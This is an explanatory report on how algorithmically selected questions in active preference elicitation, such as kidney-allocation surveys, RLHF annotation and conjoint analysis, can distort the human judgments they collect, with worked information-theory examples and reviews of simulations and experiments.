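# How machine-selected questions distort the human judgments they elicit

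## What it means for a machine to choose the questions

In active preference elicitation, an algorithm learns a person's preferences by choosing each question to ask them, usually based on their previous answers. A typical question asks which of two patients should get the one available kidney. Patient A could work 10 hours a week after the transplant, would gain 25 years of life, has three elderly dependents and has waited five years. Patient B could work 30 hours a week, would also gain 25 years, has no elderly dependents and has waited one year.

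*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) uses this pair to illustrate a query, which is one question put to a person. The pair comes from a survey of lay people described in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). The expected gain in life is the same for both patients, so it gives no reason to prefer either. Working hours favour B, while dependents and waiting time favour A. A respondent who chooses A may care about dependents, waiting time or both. Finding out which takes more questions, and a person or a machine has to choose them.

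### The loop

Keswani and colleagues give the procedure in seven lines of pseudocode. The algorithm starts with an empty record. It picks a pair of patient cases, asks the person to choose between them, adds the choice to the record, and refits its model of the person to the whole record. It repeats these steps until it has asked its allotted number of questions. In the simplest version, the model is a list of weights, one for each feature of a patient. The final model is then used in place of the person to predict choices between patients the person never saw.

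Designs differ mostly in how they pick the pair. Random selection ignores earlier answers, while active selection uses them to score candidate pairs by a criterion called a selection rule. One rule that Keswani and colleagues study picks the pair nearest to the boundary where the fitted model switches from predicting one choice to the other. Another picks the pair with the highest mutual information, which is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights on average. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on teaching robots, also uses mutual information.

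Designers use active selection because human judgments are slow and expensive to collect. Not all pairs are equally important, as *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) notes, and the model could already have predicted the answers to many random pairs. Under active selection, each query after the first depends on the earlier answers and on the kind of model the designer chose to fit, so a misleading early answer also affects what the person sees next. Keswani and colleagues found in simulations that active selection can then do no better than random selection, or worse.

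The kidney survey made little use of such a rule. In one of its two studies, 52 of the 60 pairs in a session had randomly drawn feature values, and in the other, 46 did. The researchers wrote most of the rest by hand. An active learner would give respondents the same kind of query as the one above, but would select and order the queries differently.

### Where the cases come from

A learner can draw its cases from a pool or construct them, and a constructed case is called a synthesized query. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026), on tuning automatic controllers, tries both. One method selects pairs of trajectories from a fixed dataset, and the other generates new pairs as learning proceeds. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, favour synthesis because scoring every pair in a large pool takes a lot of computation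 and the best question may not be in the data. When the question must use real items, their method first computes the ideal pair and then looks for a good substitute in the dataset.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) constructs the surroundings as well. In its example, a delivery robot must learn how its user weighs travel time against different kinds of terrain. The program draws several sets of weights that fit the answers so far, computes the best route under each, and looks for the two routes whose comparison would be most informative. An outer search alters the map, for instance by turning grass into gravel, until the two routes differ as much as possible. The user then compares two routes on a map that may not match any real place.

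Random selection does not guarantee realistic cases either. The kidney survey drew each feature value independently from a list, so it could produce a patient who would gain no years of life from the transplant yet work 50 hours a week after it. Someone who wants to know how a system will behave in a hospital needs cases drawn at random from the patients the hospital sees. Random reference questions are queries drawn this way.

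### From an answer to a preference

To refit its model the learner needs a response model, an assumption about how preferences turn into answers. The usual one gives each case x a utility u(x), a number for how much the person values it, and makes the probability of choosing A over B a logistic function of the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

For pairs, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call β the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person becomes almost certain to pick the option with the higher utility. Many applications set β to 1.

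Suppose a respondent's utility is a weighted sum, with 0.02 for each weekly working hour, 0.3 for each elderly dependent and 0.1 for each year of waiting. Patient A scores 0.4 lower on working hours, 0.9 higher on dependents and 0.4 higher on waiting, so A's total is 0.9 higher. The formula gives a probability of about 0.71 that the respondent picks A when β = 1, and about 0.94 when β = 3.

The learner uses the respondent's answer to infer the weights. Suppose it starts by giving equal probability to these weights and to a rival set in which dependents count for nothing. Under the rival set the two patients tie, so the probability of A is 0.5. If the respondent picks A, Bayes' rule raises the probability that dependents matter from 0.5 to 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.5), or about 0.59. An answer of B would lower it to about 0.37. One answer moves the estimate only a little, so learners ask for dozens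 of answers and designers want each one to be informative.

Some inconsistency in the answers is useful because it shows more than which option ranks higher. If a respondent picks A over B seven times in ten rather than every time, we can also estimate roughly how far A ranks above B, provided that the response model is right.

That proviso matters a lot because the formula contains only utilities and β. It leaves out the wording of the query, the position of the patients on the screen, and the twenty pairs that came before. If any of these sways the respondent, the learner will record the effect as a preference about patients.

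Researchers have loosened the formula in several ways. Kaufmann and colleagues mention a version in which the person follows it nine times in ten and otherwise answers at random. Nadagouda and colleagues replace the formula with a model in which answers become unreliable both when two items are nearly identical and when they are too different to compare. *Asking Smarter Questions* lets β vary from query to query, depending on which features the person is likely to attend to. Each of these changes depends on the designer correctly guessing where people go wrong.

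### Where such elicitation is in use

The largest application of pairwise comparison is training language models. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers fit a reward model, a program that scores responses, to those choices, and then train the language model to earn higher scores. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that the chosen response is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative. What the reward model learns therefore depends on which alternatives annotators saw.

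It is hard to establish how often the big developers select those pairs actively. Lambert describes the collection of human preference data as one of the most opaque parts of the process, and the mix of human and AI judgments behind the latest models is not public. Research systems are easier to inspect. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty estimates to decide which responses to send for annotation, and two of its selection rules deliberately favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. Active selection therefore does not always favour pairs that the person or the current model values almost equally.

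In robotics, the person compares two movements or routes, as in the delivery example. The Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives exoskeleton rehabilitation as a case where time is short and each question matters. Keswani and colleagues list other uses: recommender systems that question their users, a survey by Srivastava and colleagues (2019) on which notion of fairness people hold, and one by Johnston and colleagues (2023) on allocating health care.

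Mistakes are easier to catch in some of these settings than in others. A user who gets a bad film recommendation will skip the film, and the system can learn from that. A survey respondent whose answers help shape a policy on kidneys will probably never meet the patients it affects.

### When an answer is faithful

In this report, an answer is faithful if it is stable when the question is repeated, is unaffected by irrelevant features of the question, and agrees with what the person would choose or endorse in the real situation.

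Boerstler and colleagues use the example of a doctor to explain why people need to be asked the same question more than once. One day the doctor wants medical resources spread equally across hospitals, and the next day wants to treat as many patients as possible, although nothing relevant has changed. Nobody could say which policy the doctor prefers, "if either". Boerstler and colleagues note that most elicitation surveys in AI ask each participant only once and so cannot detect such changes.

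The test of irrelevant features draws on an older principle, invariance, which rational theories of choice assume. As *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) explains, a preference should not depend on how the options are described (description invariance) or on the method of asking (procedure invariance). In the kidney query, swapping the patients left and right should therefore change nothing, and a respondent who picks A should also give A the higher score when rating the patients one at a time. Whether a feature is irrelevant is sometimes open to dispute, though. An earlier query may remind a respondent of a consideration they had forgotten, and it would be odd to count the improved answer as corrupted.

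Agreement with the real situation is the hardest to check, and it can mean agreement with what people actually choose or with what they endorse on reflection. These can differ, since a doctor under pressure may choose one patient and later decide the choice was wrong. The actual choice is probably the right standard for a shopping site, but what people endorse on reflection seems better for a hospital's policy.

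The tests can disagree. A respondent who tires of weighing features might decide always to pick whoever has waited longest. Their answers will be perfectly stable and unaffected by layout, yet they might be appalled to see the rule applied in a ward. Another respondent may react to the phrase "elderly dependents" the same way every day but react differently to "parents in their care", so their answers are stable but depend on the wording. A third changes their mind between sessions after thinking it over and so fails the stability test, though the later answer may still be the one they would stand by.

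### Preferences reported and preferences built

A dispute about what the answers measure underlies the tests. Slovic opens with a story, borrowed from Tversky and Thaler, about three baseball umpires. One says he calls pitches as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them.

The first two umpires assume that there is a fact to report, and much of economics shares this assumption. Under the discovered preference hypothesis, which Plott (1996) put forward in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, people have coherent preferences that their early choices in an unfamiliar task may not reveal. With incentives and experience, they come to make considered choices that do reveal them. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, in *Preference Discovery*, develop the idea that people may not know their tastes until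 they have consumed the goods. This idea is hard to apply to moral surveys, because a respondent never lives with the outcome of giving the kidney to A and gains "experience" only by answering more questions.

Slovic sides with the third umpire. He argues that in important, complex and unfamiliar decisions, people build their preferences on the spot, with whatever strategy makes the problem manageable, rather than reading them off a "master list". They cancel what the options have in common, rely on the most prominent feature, or start from one number and adjust it. Someone answering the kidney query may cancel the 25 years that appear on both sides and decide by the three dependents. Lichtenstein and Slovic make this view the theme of their 2006 book *The Construction of Preference*, which has the same title as the article, and add that the cues people use to build preferences can mislead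 them.

Stable answers late in a session do not settle the dispute, because practice may have uncovered a preference or the respondent may have improvised a rule in the first ten queries and stuck to it. A better test is to give similar people different sequences of queries. Discovery is the more natural explanation if they reach the same judgments, and construction is if their judgments depend on the sequence. Some parts of a judgment may also be discovered while others are constructed. Keswani and colleagues cite work suggesting that people's values are fairly stable but their application of those values is not. A respondent could be sure beforehand that dependents count and still have no settled view on how many years of waiting one dependent is worth.

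If a person's preference exists before the questions, distortion is measurement error, the distance between the answer and the preference. If the person builds the preference while answering, there is no earlier preference to measure, and every procedure, including random questions, helps shape the result. The complaint against a procedure must then be that it shaped the result arbitrarily, so that another equally defensible set of questions would have produced a different preference, or that the person would reject the result on seeing how it came about. Slovic says decision analysis should be transparent, logical and free of arbitrariness. He quotes his earlier work with Gregory and Lichtenstein, which asked survey designers to act "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". On that view, a rule for selecting questions helps build the preference, even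 though its designers chose it for speed.

### Noise, systematic shift and estimation bias

Answers and estimates can go wrong in ways that call for different remedies. Noise is random variation that averages out. The respondent in the worked example picks A about seven times in ten, so enough repetitions will reveal the lean towards A. Keswani and colleagues model two sources of noise. In response noise, the utilities are fixed and a random error enters at the moment of choice, so answers change most often when the options are close. In preference noise, the weights vary from one query to the next.

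A systematic shift moves answers in one direction and does not average out with repetition. After a long run of patients who all support several relatives, three dependents may look ordinary, and the same respondent may pick A only half the time, however often a researcher replays that sequence. Kaufmann and colleagues make the same distinction between noise and systematic bias, and classify framing and order effects as bias. The standard response model accounts for noise through β but does not account for systematic shifts.

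Estimation bias can arise even when each answer is right on average. Suppose a learner stops asking about a feature once it looks unimportant. If a respondent's first few answers happen to go against patients with dependents, the learner stops asking about dependents and the weight stays too low. If those answers happen to favor such patients too strongly, the learner keeps asking, and later answers correct the overestimate. Averaged over many respondents, the weight on dependents is too low, though nobody gave a biased answer. Better wording would not fix this, so the designer has to change how the learner picks its questions or account for that selection when fitting the weights.

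## Theory: why an efficient learner asks about close calls and strange cases

A learner that selects its own questions must score them before it receives the answers. A standard score is Fisher information, which measures how precisely one answer lets the learner estimate an unknown quantity, on average. Under the logistic response model, Fisher information is highest for close calls and for pairs of cases that differ as much as possible.

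### The pull towards close calls

Let d be the difference in utility, u(A) − u(B), and set β = 1, so that the probability of choosing A is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). To find the information, take the logarithm of the probability of the answer and differentiate it with respect to d. The slope is 1 − p if the person picks A and −p if they pick B. Differentiating again gives −p(1 − p) in both cases, and Fisher information is that figure with its sign reversed:

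information about d = p(1 − p)

The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. An answer to an evenly balanced question therefore gives as much information as nearly three answers to a question where the person picks A nine times in ten, or about 25 answers to one where they pick A 99 times in a hundred. The Stanford course derives the same formula for exams, where a question is most informative about a student who has an even chance of getting it right.

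The learner can learn about d from an answer only if a different d would have made that answer noticeably more or less likely. Raising d by 0.1 raises p by about 0.025 when p is 0.5, but by only 0.001 when p is 0.99.

### The pull towards extremes

The learner's goal is to estimate the weights, which it uses to predict choices between new patients. If the two patients in a question differ by x on some feature, a change in that feature's weight changes d by x times as much. The information about the weight is therefore p(1 − p) multiplied by x².

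Suppose the value of a weekly working hour is known to be 0.02, and the learner has to estimate the value of a year of waiting, which is actually 0.1. It could compare a patient who works 5 more hours a week with one who has waited 1 more year. Each advantage is worth 0.1, so p = 0.5. If it instead compared 50 more hours with 10 more years, each advantage would be worth 1 and p would still be 0.5, but the patients would differ ten times as much and the answer would carry a hundred times the information.

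Suppose a year of waiting is really worth 0.12. The respondent would then choose the longer-waiting patient 50.5% of the time in the small comparison and 55% of the time in the large one. It takes about a hundred times as many answers to distinguish 50.5% from 50% as to distinguish 55% from 50%.

Nothing in the formula stops x from growing, so the learner picks queries at the edge of whatever range its designer allows. Theorists usually impose a limit. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, for example, assumes that the vector of numbers describing a pair has a length of at most 1, but limiting size does not make the cases realistic. To be both extreme and balanced, a pair needs one patient who is best on some features and worst on others, and another who is the reverse. If working hours run from 0 to 50 and waiting from 0 to 10 years, the ideal query compares someone who works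 50 hours and joined the list today with someone who cannot work at all and has waited a decade. Each figure may be real, but the hospital may never have to choose between two such people. With six or seven features at their limits, even the individual patients have combinations of features that nobody meets.

A pool of real cases limits this pull toward unusual pairs because the learner can't pick a pair more unusual than those in the pool. A learner that synthesizes its queries has no such limit unless the designer adds one.

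### Uncertainty sampling

The boundary rule that Keswani and colleagues study is called uncertainty sampling. It selects questions only by how close the call is. The learner computes p for every candidate pair under its current weights and asks about the pair whose p is nearest to 0.5.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* refines the rule. The goal is to predict the winner of every pair, so the learner can stop asking about a pair once the whole confidence interval for its utility difference is on one side of zero, however wide the interval is. The learner always asks about the pair for which the half-width of the interval minus the size of the estimated difference is largest. The paper illustrates the gain with n unrelated pairs, all clear-cut except one near-tie with a small difference ε. Reducing uncertainty evenly takes on the order of n/ε² answers, while the refined rule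 takes n + 1/ε² because it asks mostly about the near-tie. With ten pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 1,000 answers against 110, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that people answer near-ties exactly as the logistic formula predicts.

Uncertainty sampling has a weakness even if people do answer that way. It relies on one fitted model, which can make confident predictions about kinds of cases absent from its data. *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) gives the example of a neural network learning a target made of two separate regions. The first random examples happened to miss one region, and after ten rounds of querying, all the queries had been around the other. A learner trained on choices between kidney patients could likewise miss that a respondent makes an exception for parents of young children if no early pair included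 such a parent.

### Mutual information

A predicted probability of 0.5 can mean either that the learner has too little evidence to tell what the person wants, or that it has strong evidence that the person is indifferent. A question is worth asking only in the first case, and mutual information distinguishes the two.

The calculation uses entropy, which measures how unpredictable an answer is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

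Entropy is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. The learner takes every set of weights it still considers plausible and computes p under each. It averages these probabilities and takes the entropy of the average, which is its total uncertainty about the answer. It then takes the entropy of each p separately and averages those, which gives the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the weights. The difference is the mutual information:

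information = H(average p) − average H(p)

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, start by asking how much an answer would reduce uncertainty about the weights. Computing this directly means refitting the model for every candidate query and every possible answer, but they show that it equals the difference above, which the learner can compute without refitting. They describe the rule as a search for disagreement, because the score is high when different sets of weights confidently predict different answers.

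The table below compares three queries under two sets of weights, to which the learner assigns equal probability. The first is the set from the previous section (0.02 for a working hour, 0.3 for a dependent and 0.1 for a year of waiting), and the second gives dependents zero weight.

| Query | p(A) if dependents count | p(A) if they do not | Total uncertainty | Expected noise | Mutual information |
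|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical patients | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| The original patients A and B | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.968 | 0.934 | 0.034 |
| A has 10 more dependents, B has waited 15 more years | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.000 | 0.685 | 0.315 |

Uncertainty sampling would rank the question about the identical patients tied for first, although its answer could teach the learner nothing and its mutual information is therefore zero. The query with the most information carries about nine times as much as the original. It compares a patient who has at least ten elderly dependents with another who has waited at least fifteen years.

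Choosing questions by mutual information therefore avoids pointless close calls but not strange cases. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit here only if each set of weights predicts an answer with certainty, which requires large differences in utility and so large differences between the patients. Once the plausible weights are similar to one another, mutual information is roughly proportional to p(1 − p) times the variance of their predicted utility differences. The first factor is largest at p = 1/2, and the second grows with the square of the feature differences, so the method again favors both close calls and strange cases.

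The rule also subtracts only the noise that the response model predicts. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses the same subtraction when questioning an expert about a causal graph, and it also takes the noise term from its model of the expert. In the table, the learner assigns a probability of 0.82 to a respondent who cares about dependents picking the patient with ten more of them, because the formula assigns that probability to every utility difference of 1.5. A respondent who cannot picture such a patient may answer much less predictably.

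### The digit experiment of 1992

An early test of this approach with people went badly. The test used a method from Baum and Lang's *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*. The method takes one example from each of two categories, asks for the label of the point halfway between them, discards the half of the line that cannot contain the boundary, and repeats. Ten questions locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the original distance. The search is fast because the later questions are all very close calls. When a computer program supplied the labels, the method learned randomly generated networks with 200 hidden units with at least 98% accuracy.

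Lang and Baum then tried query learning with people and handwritten digits (*Query Learning Can Work Poorly When a Human Oracle Is Used*, 1992). An image halfway between a 5 and a 7 is not a digit. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues describe the typical query as a random-looking blur and say that people answered very inconsistently (*Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, 1997).

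*Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) quotes the original report, which describes the experiment slightly differently. Lang and Baum expected people to make mistakes if they had to type a label for each flashed image, so they let people scan through the blended images with a mouse and click on one "right at the edge of recognizability". The learner used these clicks to place its boundary.

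Three standard methods that learned from additional real examples all did better. So did simply drawing the boundary midway between the two starting images, at right angles to the line joining them, without asking any questions. Only a randomly tilted boundary did worse. The comparison with the midway boundary is the most informative because that method had no additional examples, so the human answers had made the result worse than a simple guess.

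Lang and Baum suggested that people were not competent to answer the question, and many researchers concluded that synthesized queries were useless in practice. Bary objects that finding the edge between two digits is an unnatural task and that other questions might have worked. The experiment also cannot show whether closeness or strangeness caused the problem, since every blur was both a close call and a strange case. Angluin and colleagues cite work in cognitive psychology showing that people are usually inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends, which suggests that closeness alone can cause trouble. *Active classification with comparison queries* (2017) offers an explanation based on strangeness. Real cases may fill only a thin part of the space of possible ones, and questions from outside that part may make no sense to a person.

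A respondent can see that a blur is unreadable, but a kidney query describing an impossible patient is still legible. The respondent can choose and move on, and the record will look the same as for any other pair.

Researchers responded by keeping queries close to real cases. Cohn and colleagues proposed drawing unlabelled real examples and asking only about those whose label the learner could not yet work out. Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade (2012), in *Learning using Local Membership Queries*, let the learner construct a case, but only by changing a few entries in a real one. They point out that an unrestricted learner might invent a medical record that is gibberish to any doctor. Both proposals limit strange cases but still let the learner ask about close calls.

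### Wrong answers that repetition cannot repair

Angluin and colleagues instead asked what a learner can still achieve if some answers are missing or wrong. In their terms, a "limited" query gets either the correct label or "I don't know", while a "malicious" query always gets a label, which may be wrong. An imagined adversary decides which cases get a bad answer, up to a fixed total, so the guarantees hold for the worst possible pattern of errors. The answers are also persistent, meaning that repeating a query always gets the same answer.

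If errors were independent, researchers could correct for them by repeating the question and taking the majority answer. For someone who errs three times in ten, the majority of 21 answers would be wrong only about 3% of the time. But if the error is persistent, all 21 answers are wrong. A respondent who always misreads "elderly dependents" in the same way, or always leans towards the patient on the left, makes persistent errors.

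Learners can sometimes catch a persistent error by asking about related cases. Suppose a respondent picks a patient with three dependents over a rival, but picks the same rival over an otherwise identical patient with four. If more dependents never count against a patient, one of the answers must be wrong. This check works for isolated errors but fails for a systematic shift, which moves the answers to neighbouring cases in the same direction and leaves them consistent with one another.

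For malicious queries, the algorithms also depend on a source that is never wrong. The learner can propose a complete rule, and if the rule contains a mistake, the learner receives a case the rule gets wrong. Preference elicitation has no equivalent. The closest substitute would be comparing predictions with choices the person made in real situations.

An admitted "I don't know" can be far less harmful than a wrong answer. Angluin and colleagues construct a problem in which a learner must identify a hidden group of items. With 20 items, a hidden group of three and at most three answers of "I don't know", 28 queries are enough. If up to three answers may instead be wrong, an adversary can say "no" to every item, and the learner may need 1,139 queries. This is a deliberately bad case, and in many other problems errors do only modest harm. It still gives a theoretical reason to let respondents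 say that they cannot tell, as discussed under the safeguards.

The theory is less reassuring about cases people cannot judge. In one version, the final rule may classify them in any way, since nobody can say what an image that blurs a 5 and a 7 together really is. Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1997), in *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries*, assume that real examples never fall in the unreliable zone near the boundary. A hospital cannot assume this, because some of its patients will have nearly equal claims and it still has to choose between them.

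### How one shift affects random pairs and close calls

A systematic shift is more likely to change the answer to a close call than to a clear one. Suppose, for example, that A's true value minus B's is spread evenly from −10 to 10 across the pairs a system will meet, and that something about the setting, such as a sympathetic phrase in A's description, makes A seem 1 point better than it is. The majority answer, the one a person would give more often if asked many times, is then wrong only when the true difference is between −1 and 0, because B is better but A seems better.

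That interval covers 1 unit out of 20, so the majority answer is wrong for 5% of random pairs. It is wrong for 25% of pairs within 2 of indifference, where the interval covers 1 unit out of 4, and for 50% of pairs within 1. The error rate stays at 50% in narrower bands, because half of the pairs in them favour A anyway.

The factor that makes close calls informative, p(1 − p), also makes them vulnerable. An answer that responds strongly to small changes in the weights also responds strongly to anything else that enters the comparison, so a designer who wants answers that are sensitive to preferences cannot avoid making them sensitive to wording. With β = 1 and a true difference of 0, the sympathetic phrase raises the probability of A from 50% to 73%. At a true difference of 5, the phrase raises that probability only from 99.3% to 99.8%.

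### When selection makes the error larger

The 25% figure does not by itself show that active selection produces a worse model, because the learner fits one curve to all the answers and the phrase moves that whole curve by 1. Whether the learner asks about random pairs or only about close calls, it will estimate that the person is indifferent when the true difference is −1, and its final model will mispredict the same 5% of pairs. The active learner reaches this wrong estimate with fewer questions.

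One argument for asking about extreme pairs is that they can reduce the harm from a constant shift. In the earlier comparison between working hours and waiting, the wording might add 0.1 in favour of the longer-waiting patient. If the patients differ by one year, the learner attributes the whole 0.1 to that year and estimates its value at 0.2 instead of 0.1. If they differ by ten years, it spreads the error over all ten and estimates 0.11 per year.

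The argument fails if the shift grows faster than the difference between the patients. Suppose a ten-year wait shocks respondents into adding 2 to the patient's side beyond what they would endorse on reflection. The learner then estimates each year at 0.3, a worse estimate than the 0.2 from the small comparison. The extra harm from odd cases therefore depends on how quickly answers become distorted as cases become odder, and no information formula includes that rate.

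Simulations show that early errors in the answers can steer later questions and bias the estimate, even with the right model and no shift. If the model is wrong in some other way, active selection can also do extra harm when the answers contain no errors. *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* acknowledges that its criteria all assume a correct set of hypotheses and that this "may prove to be their main weakness".

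For example, suppose a respondent values each of the first five years of waiting at 0.1 and further years at nothing, while the learner's model gives every year equal value. Because the learner favours questions with large differences, it keeps comparing patients who have just joined the list with patients who have waited ten years. It estimates that ten years are worth 0.5, or 0.05 per year. Now the hospital has to choose between a patient who has waited four years and one who has waited one year but works ten more hours a week. The respondent values the three extra years of waiting at 0.3 and the ten extra hours of work at 0.2, and so would favour the patient who has waited longer. The learner values the three years at only 0.15 and predicts the opposite choice, although every answer it received was faithful. If waiting times at the hospital rarely exceed five years, random reference questions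 would have led it to the right value of 0.1 per year.

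## Simulated respondents: when chosen questions do worse than random ones

Researchers don't know a real respondent's true weights, so they can't check a learner's estimate against them. In a simulation, they set the weights themselves, generate answers from them, and measure how closely the learner recovers them. Keswani and colleagues used simulations to test how well active selection works when respondents change their minds, reason in ways the model cannot represent, or answer erratically.

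The researchers created 50 simulated respondents for each setting, each with a random weight between −1 and 1 for every feature of a case. Cases had between 3 and 15 features, usually on a scale from 1 to 10, and respondents answered between 5 and 50 comparisons. The researchers selected these comparisons in three ways: at random, by closeness to the decision boundary (uncertainty sampling) and by mutual information. At each step, the last two methods scored 1,000 random pairs and asked about the highest-scoring pair. The researchers then used the fitted weights to predict each respondent's choices in 1,000 other comparisons.

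When respondents had stable linear preferences and made no errors, both active rules beat random questions every time. The rules' later failures therefore come from how respondents departed from those conditions.

### Preferences that change midway

In the first set of simulations, each respondent's weights changed once, for instance after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. Some respondents dropped every feature but one to simplify the task. Others started with one feature and then added the rest. A third group switched to new, unrelated weights, as a person might after adopting different moral norms.

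Active selection was ahead of random questions until the change, and how well it recovered depended on the number of features. With five features, when respondents kept only their most important feature after ten comparisons, the mutual-information rule fell behind briefly but overtook random questions within about ten more. Even after a switch to unrelated weights, it was ahead again within 20 comparisons. With ten features, when respondents simplified after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active rules did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse. Smaller changes did little harm, and both active rules recovered and stayed ahead when respondents kept their four most important features.

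Keswani and colleagues attribute the slow recovery to the learner's dependence on earlier answers. Answers from before the change distort both the fitted model and the choice of the next question. Under random selection, they distort only the fitted model.

The number of features probably matters because choices depend only on the ratios between weights. There are four ratios to relearn with five features and nine with ten, so the same 20 or 30 remaining questions have to cover about twice as many. Early success may also make recovery harder, because active questions produce a more precise estimate of the old weights than random ones do, and the new answers then have to overturn it.

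Active selection would recover in a long enough session. But people use it because they can't ask many questions, so a recovery after the fiftieth comparison is of little use. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first few answers or giving recent ones more weight, but they did not test either remedy. Both require the designer to know in advance that preferences are likely to change early.

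### Preferences the model cannot express

The learner in these simulations always assumed that each feature adds a fixed amount per unit. Some simulated respondents instead used a short decision tree, which might favour patients over 50 without distinguishing further by age. Others let features interact, for example by giving dependents more weight when the patient is young. A third group used features that were not available to the learner.

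With decision trees and many features, the mutual-information rule did slightly better than random questions after 30 comparisons. With decision trees and few features, both active rules did about as well as random questions or worse. Active selection kept its lead when there were few interactions or hidden features, but the lead shrank as their number grew.

The loss of advantage makes sense because the fitted model scores each question. A pair that looks like a close call under linear weights may be an easy choice for someone who follows an if-then rule, so the answer provides little information. Still, a badly wrong model mostly made active selection pointless rather than harmful, since random questions also led to poor predictions.

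### Noise in the answer and noise in the preference

Response noise is a random error, with standard deviation σ, at the moment of choice. Under this noise, the mutual-information rule outperformed random questions even when σ was high. At σ = 2, it began to outperform them after as few as 20 comparisons. The boundary rule outperformed random questions only when σ was small.

Under preference noise, where the weights vary around an average, both active rules did about as well as random questions at almost every noise level. When σ exceeded 1, no method learned the average weights well.

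This may be because a learner can overcome response noise by asking about patients who differ more. Suppose two patients differ on only one feature, which has a true weight of 0.5, and the response noise has a standard deviation of 2. If the patients differ by 3 points, the utility difference is 1.5 and the respondent picks the better patient 77% of the time. If they differ by 9 points, the utility difference is 4.5 and the respondent does so 99% of the time.

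If the noise is instead in the weight, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the utility difference at 3 points averages 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5. At 9 points both numbers are 4.5. The respondent picks the better patient 84% of the time in either case, so choosing a more extreme pair gains nothing. The mutual-information rule also scores questions as if noise had a fixed size, so it overrates extreme pairs.

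Part of the contrast between the two kinds of noise may, however, be due to a difference in strength. If feature values are spread evenly from 1 to 10, preference noise with σ = 1 typically changes the utility difference in a random pair by about 4, while response noise with σ = 1 changes it by about 1. Keswani and colleagues also let the noise fade as respondents gained practice. Active selection then did much better under response noise, but under preference noise it still helped only when the noise was small.

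### The winner's curse

All these failures require a respondent who changes, errs in an awkward way or does not fit the model, but estimation bias can arise without any of these. Market researchers found it in adaptive conjoint analysis, a method that infers the value of a product's features from judgments about whole products. The respondent sees two products and rates how strongly they prefer one to the other. The program then picks a new pair whose estimated values are currently as close as possible, a criterion called utility balance.

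*The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) explains the bias with a two-feature model. For example, suppose a laptop bag's handle is worth 3 to a shopper and its mesh pocket is worth 2. The program first asks how much better a bag with only the handle is than a bag with only the pocket. The true answer is 1, but the shopper's error is equally likely to be +2 or −2, so the rating is 3 or −1.

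The program next asks the most balanced question left, which compares a plain bag with a bag that has the feature that now seems less valuable. For simplicity, we assume the shopper answers this one correctly. The program works out the other feature's value from the first answer.

| Error in first answer | First answer | Second question is about | Estimate for handle | Estimate for pocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
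| +2 | 3 | Pocket | 5 | 2 |
| −2 | −1 | Handle | 3 | 4 |
| Average estimate | | | 4 | 3 |
| True value | | | 3 | 2 |

The estimates for both features are 1 too high on average. The first error makes one feature look too small and the other too large. The program always uses the second question to check the one that looks too small, so the overestimated one goes unchecked. An error of 1 is 50% of the pocket's value and 33% of the handle's, so the less valuable feature has the larger error in proportion.

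Hauser and Toubia relate this to the winner's curse in auctions. When bidders estimate the worth of the same object, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it. Similarly, the pair that looks most balanced probably looks more balanced than it is because of earlier errors. If ten pairs each have a true difference of 5 and the program's predictions have errors with a standard deviation of 2, the smallest of the ten predictions will be about 2 on average. The shopper's answer will still average 5, so the program changes its estimates to fit an answer larger than it predicted.

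A test of this explanation used simulated shoppers who valued ten features at between 0 and 100 and made errors with a standard deviation of 20. The average bias was 4.21 with utility balance and 0.11 without it. The bias disappeared when both products in every pair had the same number of features, because upward and downward corrections then cancelled out.

The most informative test kept the questions the program had chosen but generated new errors for the answers. The bias fell to 0.20, so it came from the link between the questions and the errors that had led to them, not from the balanced questions themselves. In another run, the bias grew over roughly the first 20 questions and then levelled off. A researcher who saw only the estimates might mistake this growth for a change in the shopper's tastes.

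### Real shoppers and laptop bags

Hauser and Toubia also reanalysed a survey on laptop bags in which 88 people answered a fixed set of questions and 80 answered questions chosen by the adaptive program. The estimated feature values were 42% larger on average in the adaptive group. Some of the differences would have changed a business decision. For example, the estimated value of a handle was about $16 with the fixed questions and about $28 with the adaptive ones, so a company deciding whether to sell one for $20 would have reached opposite conclusions.

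Response error was 16% larger for the adaptive questions. Some researchers had expected it to be smaller, reasoning that people think harder about difficult pairs. The survey results don't support this, at least when people answer with ratings.

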